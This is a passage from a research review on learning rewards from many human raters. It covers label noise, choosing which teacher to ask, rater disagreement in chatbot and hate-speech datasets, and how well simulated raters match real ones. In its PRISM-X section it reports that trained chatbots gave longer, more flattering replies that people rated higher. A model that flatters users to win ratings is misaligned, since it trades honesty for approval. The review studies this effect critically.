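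|---|---|---|
| 15% | 70% | 2 times as many |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times as many |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times as many |
| 50% | None | No number is enough |
| 75% | 50%, in the wrong direction | More labels make it worse |

The thesis found significant losses at a 25% reversal rate in every case except the pendulum when the program chose the questions on which its reward models disagreed most. Without reversals, the spacecraft's final reward was about −1,000 when the program chose questions this way and −2,200 when it chose them at random. With reversals, the reward fell as low as −30,000 when questions were chosen by disagreement and −18,000 when they were chosen at random. Choosing questions by disagreement helped when labels were consistent, but it seemed to make the harder tasks more vulnerable to conflicting labels.

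Páez Franco limited the number of labels because of computing constraints, which may explain why 25% did so much damage. *LEMUR* used 3,900 labels per teacher and tolerated 15% reversals, a rate that would roughly double the labels needed. The thesis also used only three training runs per condition, and its significance tests compared rewards from the last 20 episodes, so they are weak evidence of how much results would vary between runs.

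Randomly reversing 25% of labels simulates noise around one reward, but once the labels are pooled, they have the same distribution as labels from a population in which 25% of teachers want the exact opposite of what everyone else wants. The experiment therefore also describes one kind of conflict, though an extreme one, since real opponents usually share some goals, such as keeping the robot upright. It describes that conflict only from the majority's side because it scored policies by the original reward. A policy that scored badly might have suited the other 25% better.

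### Choosing whom to ask

If teachers differ in skill but share the same goal, a learner can get more from its feedback by choosing whom to ask. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, formalised this choice as a hidden utility bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. At each step, the system does one of two things:

- It pulls an arm, which produces a random item. The system receives the item's utility but can't see how much it was.
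- It asks a teacher to compare two items. It learns the answer and pays that teacher's fee.

All teachers have the same utility function and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, but they differ in reliability, η. The system keeps a probability distribution over the possible utilities and over what each arm produces. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected total utility, giving later rewards less weight.

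In the main test, a program recommended conferences to a student. It didn't know how relevant applied, benchmark and theory papers were, but it could ask three professors. Active selection earned more than methods that gathered feedback for a fixed 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped. It also did better when it could choose which professor to ask than when it was given one at random. With random professors, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

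The fixed-schedule methods were fairly weak baselines. The professors had reliabilities of 0, 0.01 and 50, and these methods based their estimates on the one with reliability 0.01. Even when two kinds of paper differed in relevance by 7, that professor picked the more relevant one only 52% of the time. The experiment shows that it helps to avoid nearly useless teachers, but it doesn't compare active selection with always asking the best teacher.

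A second experiment simulated a vaccine trial and treated three kinds of COVID-19 test as teachers, since they differ in accuracy and price. Active selection found the best vaccine with few tests. A program that vaccinated at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward because it paid no testing fees, but it never learned which vaccine was best. Whether querying teachers is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the goal is to earn reward during the trial or to learn something useful for later.

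### Why a less reliable teacher can be more informative

Sometimes the best teacher to ask is a less reliable one. Suppose applied papers are worth 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% applied and 20% theory papers, averaging 6.6, and another has 20% applied and 80% benchmark papers, averaging 5.6. If applied papers were worth 6 instead, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. A teacher who never makes mistakes gives the same answers in both cases, but an imperfect teacher's error rate reveals how far apart the papers are in value, as earlier sections explained.

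We can calculate how much error is ideal. Fisher information measures how much one answer narrows down an unknown quantity. For a gap of Δ, one comparison provides

I = η² · σ(ηΔ) · [1 − σ(ηΔ)].

The table gives the values for a gap of 1.

| Reliability η | Chance of picking the better item | Information about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
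| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

The teacher that provides the most information about the gap between two items is right about 92% of the time. A nearly perfect teacher provides only about 1% as much, but it is the best choice for learning which item is better.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with restaurant recommendations. Its 21 simulated teachers had the same preferences about cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness, but their reliability (η) ranged from 0 to 4. For each question, the program chose the teacher whose answer would reduce its expected error most. Over 100 questions, this beat asking a random teacher, always asking one with η = 1, and always asking the most reliable one. The program first asked reliable teachers, to learn which features people liked, and then less reliable ones, to learn how much people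 liked each feature.

The result assumes that the program knows each teacher's reliability and that mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model. If a teacher errs because of fatigue or a misunderstanding, mistakes may not become more common as the gap in value between the options shrinks, so little can be learned from them about the gap's size. The result therefore doesn't show that careless raters are useful in general.

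Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate teachers' reliability. If teachers compare the same two items, each teacher's reliability, η, is proportional to log[(1 − P)/P], where P is the chance that the teacher picks the worse item. In simulations with two teachers whose reliabilities were 0.01 and 1, the typical error was about 0.25. That is small enough to tell these two apart, but might be too large to separate teachers of similar reliability.

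The estimate also requires everyone to agree on which item is worse. A teacher with opposed values would often pick the item the program rates as worse, and so would look unreliable. The researchers leave value conflicts to social choice theory, but they warn that biased reliability estimates could lead a system to ask some groups less often.

### Crowds of unequal reliability

In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) estimated trainers' reliability during training. Their four simulated trainers judged single actions as right or wrong and were correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. If a trainer is correct with probability C, each net vote for an action multiplies its odds of being the best one by C/(1 − C). A vote from the 90% trainer multiplies the odds by 9, and one from the 60% trainer by 1.5.

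If these four trainers make mistakes independently, a simple majority vote on a yes-or-no judgement, with ties broken at random, would be correct about 74% of the time. Weighting each vote by the trainer's true reliability would raise this to 91%. Part of the gain comes from the worst trainer, whose C is below one half, so that trainer's vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

In a small game based on Pac-Man, Erskine and colleagues compared an agent that estimated C with one that always assumed it was 0.8. The fixed assumption worked badly when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, while the estimating agent did well throughout. When the true value was 0.8, the fixed assumption gave the best result. Estimating C therefore protects against a wrong assumption, but a developer who can measure reliability in advance should use that measurement.

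The full method also asks for feedback on the actions the agent is most uncertain about. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a virtual adult's blood sugar stayed in the healthy range 61% of the time without feedback, 80% with feedback on random actions and 89% with feedback on uncertain ones. The pattern was the same for a virtual child and adolescent. Choosing actions by uncertainty made little difference in games with many good routes to the goal, where most actions were acceptable. In all these tests the agent also received the task's true reward, which makes learning easier than learning from feedback alone. The diabetes test didn't include a comparison with an equally weighted crowd, so it doesn't show how much the reliability estimates contributed.

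This approach would be harmful if the trainers had opposed values. Suppose 70% of trainers want a robot to move quickly, 30% want it to move slowly, and nobody makes mistakes. An algorithm that assumes a single correct answer would probably treat the minority as reliably wrong whenever the two groups disagree. If it estimated their reliability at below one half, it would count their votes against fast movement as votes for it, which would be worse for them than weighting all trainers equally.

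### How much pooling costs

Most of these results show that separate labels improve predictions of what opposed teachers will choose. Gopinadh and colleagues found this for writing style, as Poddar and colleagues had in earlier text experiments. The cheetah task is an exception, since PbMORL's single reward model did as well as separate ones when it was given the weights behind each label.

The effect on the finished policy depends much more on the setup. If teachers share most of their goals, as on the cheetah, a policy trained on their average should serve both. If they want opposite things, any improvement for one is a loss for the other, however well the method learns. If their goals partly conflict, as in Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, a single reward model can serve the majority but fail the minority. Xue and colleagues report that their method restored the performance of existing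 algorithms in all the robot tasks they tested, but the annotators in those tests differed only in skill.

These robot experiments leave the choice of aggregation rule largely untested, because the methods also differ in their number of policies, training algorithm or access to shared experience. A fairer comparison would hold those factors constant and score each rule on a single policy that both teachers must share.

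## What do real raters' disagreements consist of?

*Diverging Preferences* studied how real raters disagree by examining the individual labels in two sets of chatbot data. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. A pair counted as divided if raters preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. Divided pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Raters had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

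The researchers listed ten causes of disagreement after examining 100 pairs that divided raters in each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, and could assign several causes to a pair.

| Source of division | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
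| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. But the table records how the responses differ, not why each rater chose one. Two raters might split over a long answer because one likes detail, or because the other didn't finish reading it. The last row covers the chatbot's errors, which some raters missed or minded less than others, so it doesn't measure how often raters were wrong. The samples are also small, so a figure of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

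Raters may also disagree about an ambiguous request without having opposed values. In one example, a user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response describes the server, and the other gives a command prompt. A clarifying question would show which the user wanted.

When raters were divided in these ways, reward models still scored one response well above the other. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated scores, gave the two responses an average gap of 1.57 points when no rater opposed the majority's choice. The gap was 1.22 on divided pairs, and 1.34 on pairs where raters significantly preferred opposite responses. Training on every label instead of the majority verdict weakened reward models' preferences on agreed pairs as well as divided ones. Reward models generalise, so a model trained on labels from raters who usually like longer answers will probably favour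 the longer answer even when those raters are split.

A reward model that predicts a distribution of scores, much like distributional preference learning, detected divided pairs better. Its result was 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Disagreements that ordinary comparisons miss

Raters can reveal a preference only if the responses they see differ in the relevant way. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by surveying 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample was nationally representative on age, gender, education and region, and the US sample was also representative on race.

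Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a funny wedding toast, and picked one of four responses. These were the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, a balanced response, and two responses that expressed opposite values. For most prompts, the opposite values came from one of two contrasts in the World Values Survey: traditional against secular-rational values, or survival (economic and physical security) against self-expression. Each choice scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and a person's average score on each contrast gave their position on it.

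In every country, positions clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people leaned towards each of the four combinations of values. The five countries looked similar, even though these contrasts explain large differences between countries in the original survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect that everyday prompts aren't political enough to reveal those differences. For prompts like these, a separate policy for each country would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

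Some of the spread within countries may be chance, because each person saw only about seven prompts per contrast, assuming the two contrasts were equally common. A person choosing at random among the three written responses would typically end up about 0.15 from the middle. Comparing each person's positions on two halves of their prompts would show how much of the spread reflects lasting preferences.

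The survey also found that when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular-rational and self-expressive, which matched the positions of only 41% of people. On average, a set of four sampled answers included a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Agreement rates in ordinary preference data may therefore overstate how much people agree, because the responses they compare express similar values.

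Zhang and colleagues used this kind of prompting to build Community Alignment, a separate dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions split on a single question. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but the full set isn't nationally representative.

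### Labels without a stable preference

A label may not express a lasting preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check for this before deciding how to aggregate labels. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers.

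Labels can be ranked by how much they reveal about a rater's values. Non-attitudes reveal nothing, because the rater has no view but has to answer. One participant in the PRISM dataset scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Constructed preferences reveal a little. The rater forms them on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so they can change with the wording. Genuine preferences reveal the most and tend to survive a delay or a rewording. A separate category, measurement artefacts, covers faults in the task and careless reading, such as a high score for a reply that only repeats the user's message.

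The proposed diagnostics test a rater's consistency by repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the responses, or comparing the rater's answers to several items about the same value. The researchers treat differences of up to 15 points on a 100-point scale as consistent. These checks can't detect when raters understand the criterion differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass every test.

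The diagnostics also don't separate the categories on their own. The researchers classified a large swing as a non-attitude if they couldn't imagine anyone having a view on the content, and as a constructed preference if they could see several reasonable ways to judge it. Their finding that greetings produce non-attitudes and political questions mostly produce constructed preferences therefore results partly from how they classified the swings.

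In *PluriHarms*, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), the same 100 people scored 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used it to test whether people score a request the same way when it is reworded. They found three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. People scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse, but people scored the milder one more than 15 points higher 8% of the time. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent or worse, and others might disagree.

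### Does filtering remove a point of view?

The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers first sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ expected variance of as many of the rater's scores drawn at random.

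They then simulated panels of five raters, who classified each prompt as harmful or not by majority, using a cut-off score of 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 (7.3%). The headline figure of 18.7% appears to be the sum of the two, or 28 of 150. If so, filtering out the less consistent half would reverse 11.3% of verdicts.

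The reported 13.2-point shift in the average harm score needs a similar correction, because it is the difference between the two halves. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by about 6.6 points.

The filter may remove people with a particular view as well as unreliable ones, and the formula makes this likely. Suppose one rater judges by topic and gives every prompt about weapons 80 and every prompt about privacy 20. Another judges by intent and, on both topics, gives malicious requests 80 and innocent ones 20. Each would repeat their own scores if asked again tomorrow. But the first rater's inconsistency is 0 and the second's is about 1, a score the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at 11 levels of harm, so a careful rater has good reason to score prompts on the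 same theme differently.

The results also fit the objection. Raters with higher inconsistency gave lower harm scores on average (a correlation of −0.65), so the filter removes the more permissive half of the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, which is some evidence that the filter doesn't single out a demographic group. The filter could still exclude a point of view, because people with the same background can hold very different views about harm. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower harm scores, but raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included.

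Most raters had an inconsistency below 1, so their scores followed the themes more closely than random answers would. Some of the permissive scores could still come from inattention. Repeating identical prompts would be a fairer test, because it would keep permissive raters who give the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items adds about 5% to the cost of labelling. They leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

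### Rules, thresholds and majority labels

If raters are consistent, researchers can try to work out the rules they follow. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* does this from labels alone, because raters' own explanations take effort to collect and may be wrong. The method identifies which of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, each text contains. It then fits each rater's labels with a simple rule that treats a text as safe unless certain concepts appear. One rater's rule might mark a text as unsafe if it mentions any weapon, while another's might do so only if the text also includes instructions.

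The rules predicted AI raters' labels with more than 80% accuracy. When applied to human ratings in DICES, a chatbot safety dataset, the rules showed that raters interpreted the instructions differently and that demographic groups had systematically different priorities.

The remedy for a disagreement depends on its cause. Raters who judge the user's question when they should judge only the chatbot's reply need better training. A ban on "offensive language" that doesn't say whether teachers may quote it needs clearer wording. The inferred rules can't always distinguish these problems from conflicting values, since a consistent rule may come from a misunderstanding as easily as from a value. The method also assumes that no concept makes a text safer, so it can't easily represent a rater who accepts a slur in a history lesson but not elsewhere.

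*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied what majority labels hide in HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the 950 disputed posts divided them only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. That is moderately more than the roughly one third expected if disagreements were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels.

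HateXplain's raters also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which gives some evidence about whether their disagreements were mistakes. On posts at the hateful–offensive boundary, 58% of rater pairs who chose different labels had highlighted mostly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who disagreed and 0.57 for pairs who agreed. If disagreements came mainly from misreading, the overlap should be lower for pairs who disagreed. The raters seem to have noticed the same things but drawn the line between offensive and hateful in different places.

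A BERT classifier trained on majority labels matched those labels on 80% of unanimous posts but only 58% of disputed ones. Its confidence still averaged 71% when it misclassified a boundary post. Training on the share of votes for each label didn't significantly improve accuracy. Giving each frequent rater a separate output reduced confidence on these errors to 50%, but accuracy on disputed posts fell to 55%.

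Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't make up for labels that omit disagreement. But the accuracy gap exaggerates the problem. When raters split two to one on a post, one of them picked at random matches the majority label only 67% of the time, so 80% isn't a reasonable target. The misplaced confidence is better evidence of harm, because a moderation system could act on it without human review.

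Three ratings also aren't enough to tell whether a lone dissenter holds a minority view or made a mistake. Suppose 20% of people consider a post hateful, the rest consider it offensive, and nobody makes mistakes. A panel of three will unanimously label it offensive 51% of the time, split two to one for offensive 38% of the time, and label it hateful by majority 10% of the time. If everybody instead held the same view and each rater independently made a mistake 10% of the time, there would still be a lone dissenter 24% of the time.

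### How many raters are enough?

More raters per item give a more precise estimate of how opinion divides on it. If 60% of the population favours one label, the standard error of the estimated share is 28 percentage points with 3 raters, 15 with 10 and 5 with 100. But a developer with a fixed budget then has to label fewer items.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examined this trade-off for tests that compare AI models. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the researchers built a simulator from five datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness. They used it to generate ratings for two models, one worse by a known amount, and checked which ways of spending the budget reliably detected the difference. Capturing the range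 of opinion generally took more than ten raters per item, compared with the usual three to five. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if the developer divided them well.

The best way to divide ratings between items and raters depends on the measure. Many items with a few raters each are better for accuracy against the majority label. Fewer items with many raters each are better for total variation, which measures how far apart two distributions of answers are. A 90–10 split and a 60–40 split have the same majority label, but their total variation distance is 0.3.

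This helps explain a result that seems to point the other way. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating for each document than with two ratings for half as many. Suppose the goal is an average score, and B ratings cover B/K items with K raters each. If raters vary independently, the variance of the average is

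(K · variance between items + variance between raters) / B.

This grows with K, so extra raters per item only make the average less precise. Extra raters help when the developer wants to know how people are split on each item.

Even ten may be too few once researchers account for who gave each rating. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that, for one error measure, modelling raters' behaviour across items raised the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. A rater who is strict about one item is probably strict about the next, so 20 ratings from one person are less informative about a population than 20 from different people.

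These studies are about testing models, not training them. A developer can train a pooled reward model on one label per pair, but can't tell from those labels which questions divide people.

### How well do scripted teachers match real raters?

The usual scripted teacher has stable preference weights and makes independent errors. Real raters most plausibly fit this description when one response is clearly better than the other. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences in such cases, and that their disagreement is mostly random error.

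Disagreements about style may fit nearly as well. A fixed weight on length describes someone who prefers short answers on every subject, and length is the most common source of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But neither dataset's list of causes shows that the same people consistently prefer short answers. Community Alignment could help test this, since half its raters made at least 67 comparisons.

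Fixed weights work less well for ambiguous requests, where a rater's choice depends on which reading came to mind. They also fit harm judgements on unfamiliar technical subjects poorly. Rewording changed people's scores by more than 30 points in 24% of cases for the reactor prompts and 22% for prompts about finding security flaws in software, but only 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

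For hate speech, simulated teachers may need to differ more in their thresholds than in their weights. Two raters could agree on how bad every post is and still disagree about how bad a post must be to count as hate speech. If they differed only in that threshold, they would agree on which of two posts is worse. So some disagreement over categories may disappear when developers ask for comparisons, and experiments that give every simulated teacher the same threshold can't reproduce that disagreement.

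The assumption that raters' errors are independent is the hardest to defend. The average score for one reactor prompt was 15 points higher than for the other. If the two requests are equivalent, the wording shifted many people's scores in the same direction.

Real raters' errors may also be related to their values, which isn't the case for Kim and colleagues' simulated users. In PluriHarms, the raters who scored as less consistent were also more permissive. If these raters' ratings are noisier, averaging separately learned rewards without rescaling would favour stricter raters. But if the permissive raters are instead making finer distinctions within each theme, a simulation that treated them as noisy would misrepresent their values.

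## How well do simulated teachers predict results with real people?

Simulated teachers can match real people in three ways. Their labels can be the same as people's, rank training methods in the same order, or produce the same policy. A match in one of these ways doesn't guarantee a match in the others.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer short answers, and a simulator copies their labels but reverses a random fifth of them. Although only 80% of its labels match the raters', 62% still favour short answers, so pooled training learns the right preference. Suppose another simulator copies nine-tenths of the raters and gives the majority's answer for everyone else. At least 90% of its labels are right, but they don't record the remaining raters' own preferences, so no aggregation rule could use them to protect those people.

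### Human and scripted labels for robots

The first level is easy to check because a person and a scripted teacher can label the same clips of a robot. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) did this for simulated robots that crossed a maze, hopped, walked or moved objects with an arm. The scripted teacher picked the clip with the higher total task reward. The researchers served as the human teachers and compared 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset.

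The two kinds of teacher often disagreed. In one pair, the scripted teacher preferred the clip in which the robot was closer to its goal, while the person preferred the other because the robot in the first clip had flipped over. The human teachers had written instructions to mark down robots that fell, wandered or landed unsteadily, and the task reward did not capture all of this. Some of the disagreement therefore came from different criteria rather than human error.

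Kim and colleagues then trained policies with three reward models. The simplest scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. The second lets a moment's score depend on what happened earlier in the clip. The third, the Preference Transformer, also learns how much each moment matters:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ wₜrₜ(A) − Σ wₜrₜ(B)),

where rₜ is the score at step t and wₜ is its weight, which depends on the whole clip. A fall can then outweigh many ordinary steps. The table gives average results on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, except for the arm, where the figures are success rates.

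| Reward model | Maze, scripted | Maze, human | Hopping and walking, scripted | Hopping and walking, human | Arm, scripted | Arm, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate moments | 26 | 20 | 80 | 62 | 77 | 73 |
| With earlier events | 39 | 24 | 86 | 71 | 73 | 69 |
| Preference Transformer | 50 | 49 | 80 | 84 | 78 | 75 |

Both simpler models did worse with human labels than with scripted ones on all three kinds of task, while the Preference Transformer did about as well with either. The scripted teacher adds up rewards with equal weight, which is also how the simplest model works, so testing that model on scripted labels overstates how well it does with real people.

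The second level, the ranking of methods, was more consistent between scripted and human teachers. The order was the same for both in the maze and arm tasks. For hopping and walking, the second model ranked first with scripted labels, but the Preference Transformer ranked first with human labels. This reversal comes from one of the four datasets, a mixture of expert and mediocre hopping on which results varied greatly between runs. Without that dataset, the Preference Transformer would also rank first with scripted labels, scoring 94 against 85 and 79 for the other two methods.

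These scores are weaker evidence about the third level, because they measure task reward even when the policy learned from people who followed somewhat different criteria. A policy those people liked could therefore score lower. The researchers did compare some of the finished maze policies by eye, without knowing which was which, and preferred those trained with the Preference Transformer.

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They combined the Preference Transformer with two reinforcement learning algorithms. Human and scripted labels gave similar results with one algorithm, but scripted labels gave much worse results with the other. The reward model was the same in both cases, so the effect of changing the teacher also depends on how the policy learns. The researchers' own method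 skips the reward model and trains the policy to act more like the preferred clips than the rejected ones, and it had the highest average with either kind of label.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a small gap between results with scripted labels and results with human ones. Its method starts from about ten labelled pairs and uses a network trained on videos to spread those labels to thousands of similar clips. Over seven tasks, it averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. Most of the difference comes from one walking task, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. On the other six, the averages were 73.7 and 72.9.

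That comparison covers only one method, so it can't show whether human labels would change how methods rank. It also leaves out a hopping dataset on which Luu and colleagues used human labels throughout, because scripted labels were ineffective for every method they tried. Kim and colleagues had found scripted labels better on the same dataset for all three of their reward models. With the simplest model, the score was 63 with scripted labels and 12 with human labels. It is therefore hard to predict from one experiment how much a scripted teacher will distort the results of the next.

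Scripted tests can also hide how much labelling a method needs. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, note that an earlier method used 25,000 comparisons to teach a robot to open a drawer. One person working at the pace of *LEMUR*'s human teachers would need about 60 hours to provide them. Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on ten earlier tasks before adapting it to a new one, which generally gave the same performance with a twentieth of the labels.

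In all these experiments, the teachers judged progress towards a single goal. Scripted and human labels can lead to similar policies in that setting because the better clip often still ranks higher despite errors and small differences in criteria. *LEMUR*'s human pilot did use opposed preferences, but its teachers were researchers playing assigned roles. None of this work tests whether scripted teachers disagree in the way real people do.

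### Early validation with text

For language models, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes *AlpacaFarm* as an early benchmark for the claim that simulated judgements can approximate human feedback. *AlpacaFarm* went as far as the second level. It trained the same set of methods separately on labels from simulated annotators and on about 10,000 human comparisons, and the resulting models ranked in much the same order.

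That was useful evidence for developers who wanted to compare training algorithms cheaply. But the experiment pooled the labels from each source, so it tested whether the simulator could reproduce a crowd's overall judgment, not whether the simulated annotators disagreed on the same questions, or in the same groups, as the people they replaced.

### The same people, two years later

*PRISM-X* tested simulators on identifiable individuals. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had contributed to the PRISM dataset. They described themselves, their values and how they wanted AI systems to behave, then talked to chatbots and scored the responses. In 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to try four models:

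- Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, without further training
- the same model trained by DPO on everyone's PRISM labels, pooled
- the same model with personalised training
- a Llama model of 8 or 70 billion parameters, with a description of the user in its prompt

The personalised version learned a short numerical code for each user, built from components that all users shared. Its training loss was

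α · L(with the user's code) + (1 − α) · L(with a generic code),

where L is the DPO loss. The first term teaches the model individual tastes, and the second keeps it useful for people it doesn't know.

Each participant held four rounds of conversation, about a topic of their choice, their values, a controversy and their emotional wellbeing. In every round they sent one opening prompt to all four models, without knowing which was which, and picked the best reply. They then talked to each model separately before ranking and rating all four.

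| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Final rating out of 100, compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| No further training | 22.0% | – |
| User described in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training achieved three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personalisation added only 1.5 points, and its lead in the final rankings was not statistically significant. This seems to contradict the experiments with opposed simulated users, in which a single reward model often failed. Kirk and colleagues did not find that training on people who want contradictory things served each of them less well, though they had expected that it might.

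This result suggests that PRISM users share many preferences, but it doesn't show that pooling works when people want opposite answers to the same question. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same responses, and the pooled model could learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like. Each person also gave only about 46 scores across about five conversations, which may be too few to learn an unusual taste.

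Longer answers explain some of the benefit of training. Both trained models gave first replies of about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the untrained model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters raised the odds of being chosen by 57%. After an adjustment for length, personalised training still had a significant advantage over the untrained model, while the advantage of pooled training shrank more.

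The two trained models were also more flattering and tried harder to build a relationship with the user, and people gave higher ratings for both traits. Even a simulator that reproduced these ratings perfectly would not show whether people benefit from using such a chatbot for months.

### Right about the models, wrong about the people

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, playing each participant. They gave it the person's demographic details, values and stated wishes for AI behaviour. It ranked the models after reading the person's four conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

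The table compares the simulators' rankings with people's. The first row concerns each model's overall popularity, estimated with an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to full rankings. For the next two rows, the researchers turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking that person gave directly.

| Measure | Simulator reading the person's conversations | Simulator holding its own | People |
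|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with models' popularity | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Matches the person's favourite | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Orders a pair of models as the person did (approximate) | 61% | 56% | 79% |
| Ranks the first model shown best | 33.8% | 44.9% | 24.1% |
| Ranks the last model shown best | 15.0% | 7.2% | 28.6% |

The excellent result in the first row comes from comparing only four models, two of which people clearly preferred. The simulator that was given real conversations also ranked pooled training slightly ahead of personalised training, the reverse of the order in the human study. The other version got the order right. The two models were so close that a small error could swap them, but researchers are often interested in differences that small.

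Random guessing would pick a person's favourite 25% of the time. But the personalised model came first in roughly a third of people's final rankings, judging by the odds the study reports. A program that ignored the profiles and always named that model would therefore have done about as well as the simulator that held its own conversations.

The 69% benchmark is fairest to the simulator that read the person's conversations, because the simulator and the person judged the same text. The other simulator judged conversations that the person never had, and a real participant might also have changed favourites after talking to the same models again. Even so, 40% is far below 69%. Outdated profiles probably don't explain the gap, because 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 still reflected their wishes.

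The target for a simulator also depends on how researchers measure preference, and a simulator can't match all the measures at once because they often disagree. People often favoured the same model across their ratings, their rankings and the amount they would pay. But the model they spoke to first, or wrote the most to, matched their stated favourite in only about 30% to 39% of cases.

A simulator can predict average ratings well but individual rankings poorly, partly because the researchers randomised the order of the models. The simulator that held its own conversations was about six times as likely to favour the first model shown as the last. Each of the four models appeared equally often in each position, so this bias largely cancelled out in the averages, but it still affected the individual rankings. If a developer always listed the new model first, the same bias would make that model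 look better than it is.

Length, flattery and specific detail biased simulated rankings about as much as human ones, but the simulated users' own conversations were much less lifelike. They favoured familiar debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while people also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Simulated users resembled one another far more than real users did, especially in conversations about their emotional wellbeing. They wrote polished messages, repeated details from their profiles and praised the chatbot. They averaged 3.4 for flattery on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 1.2 for real users.

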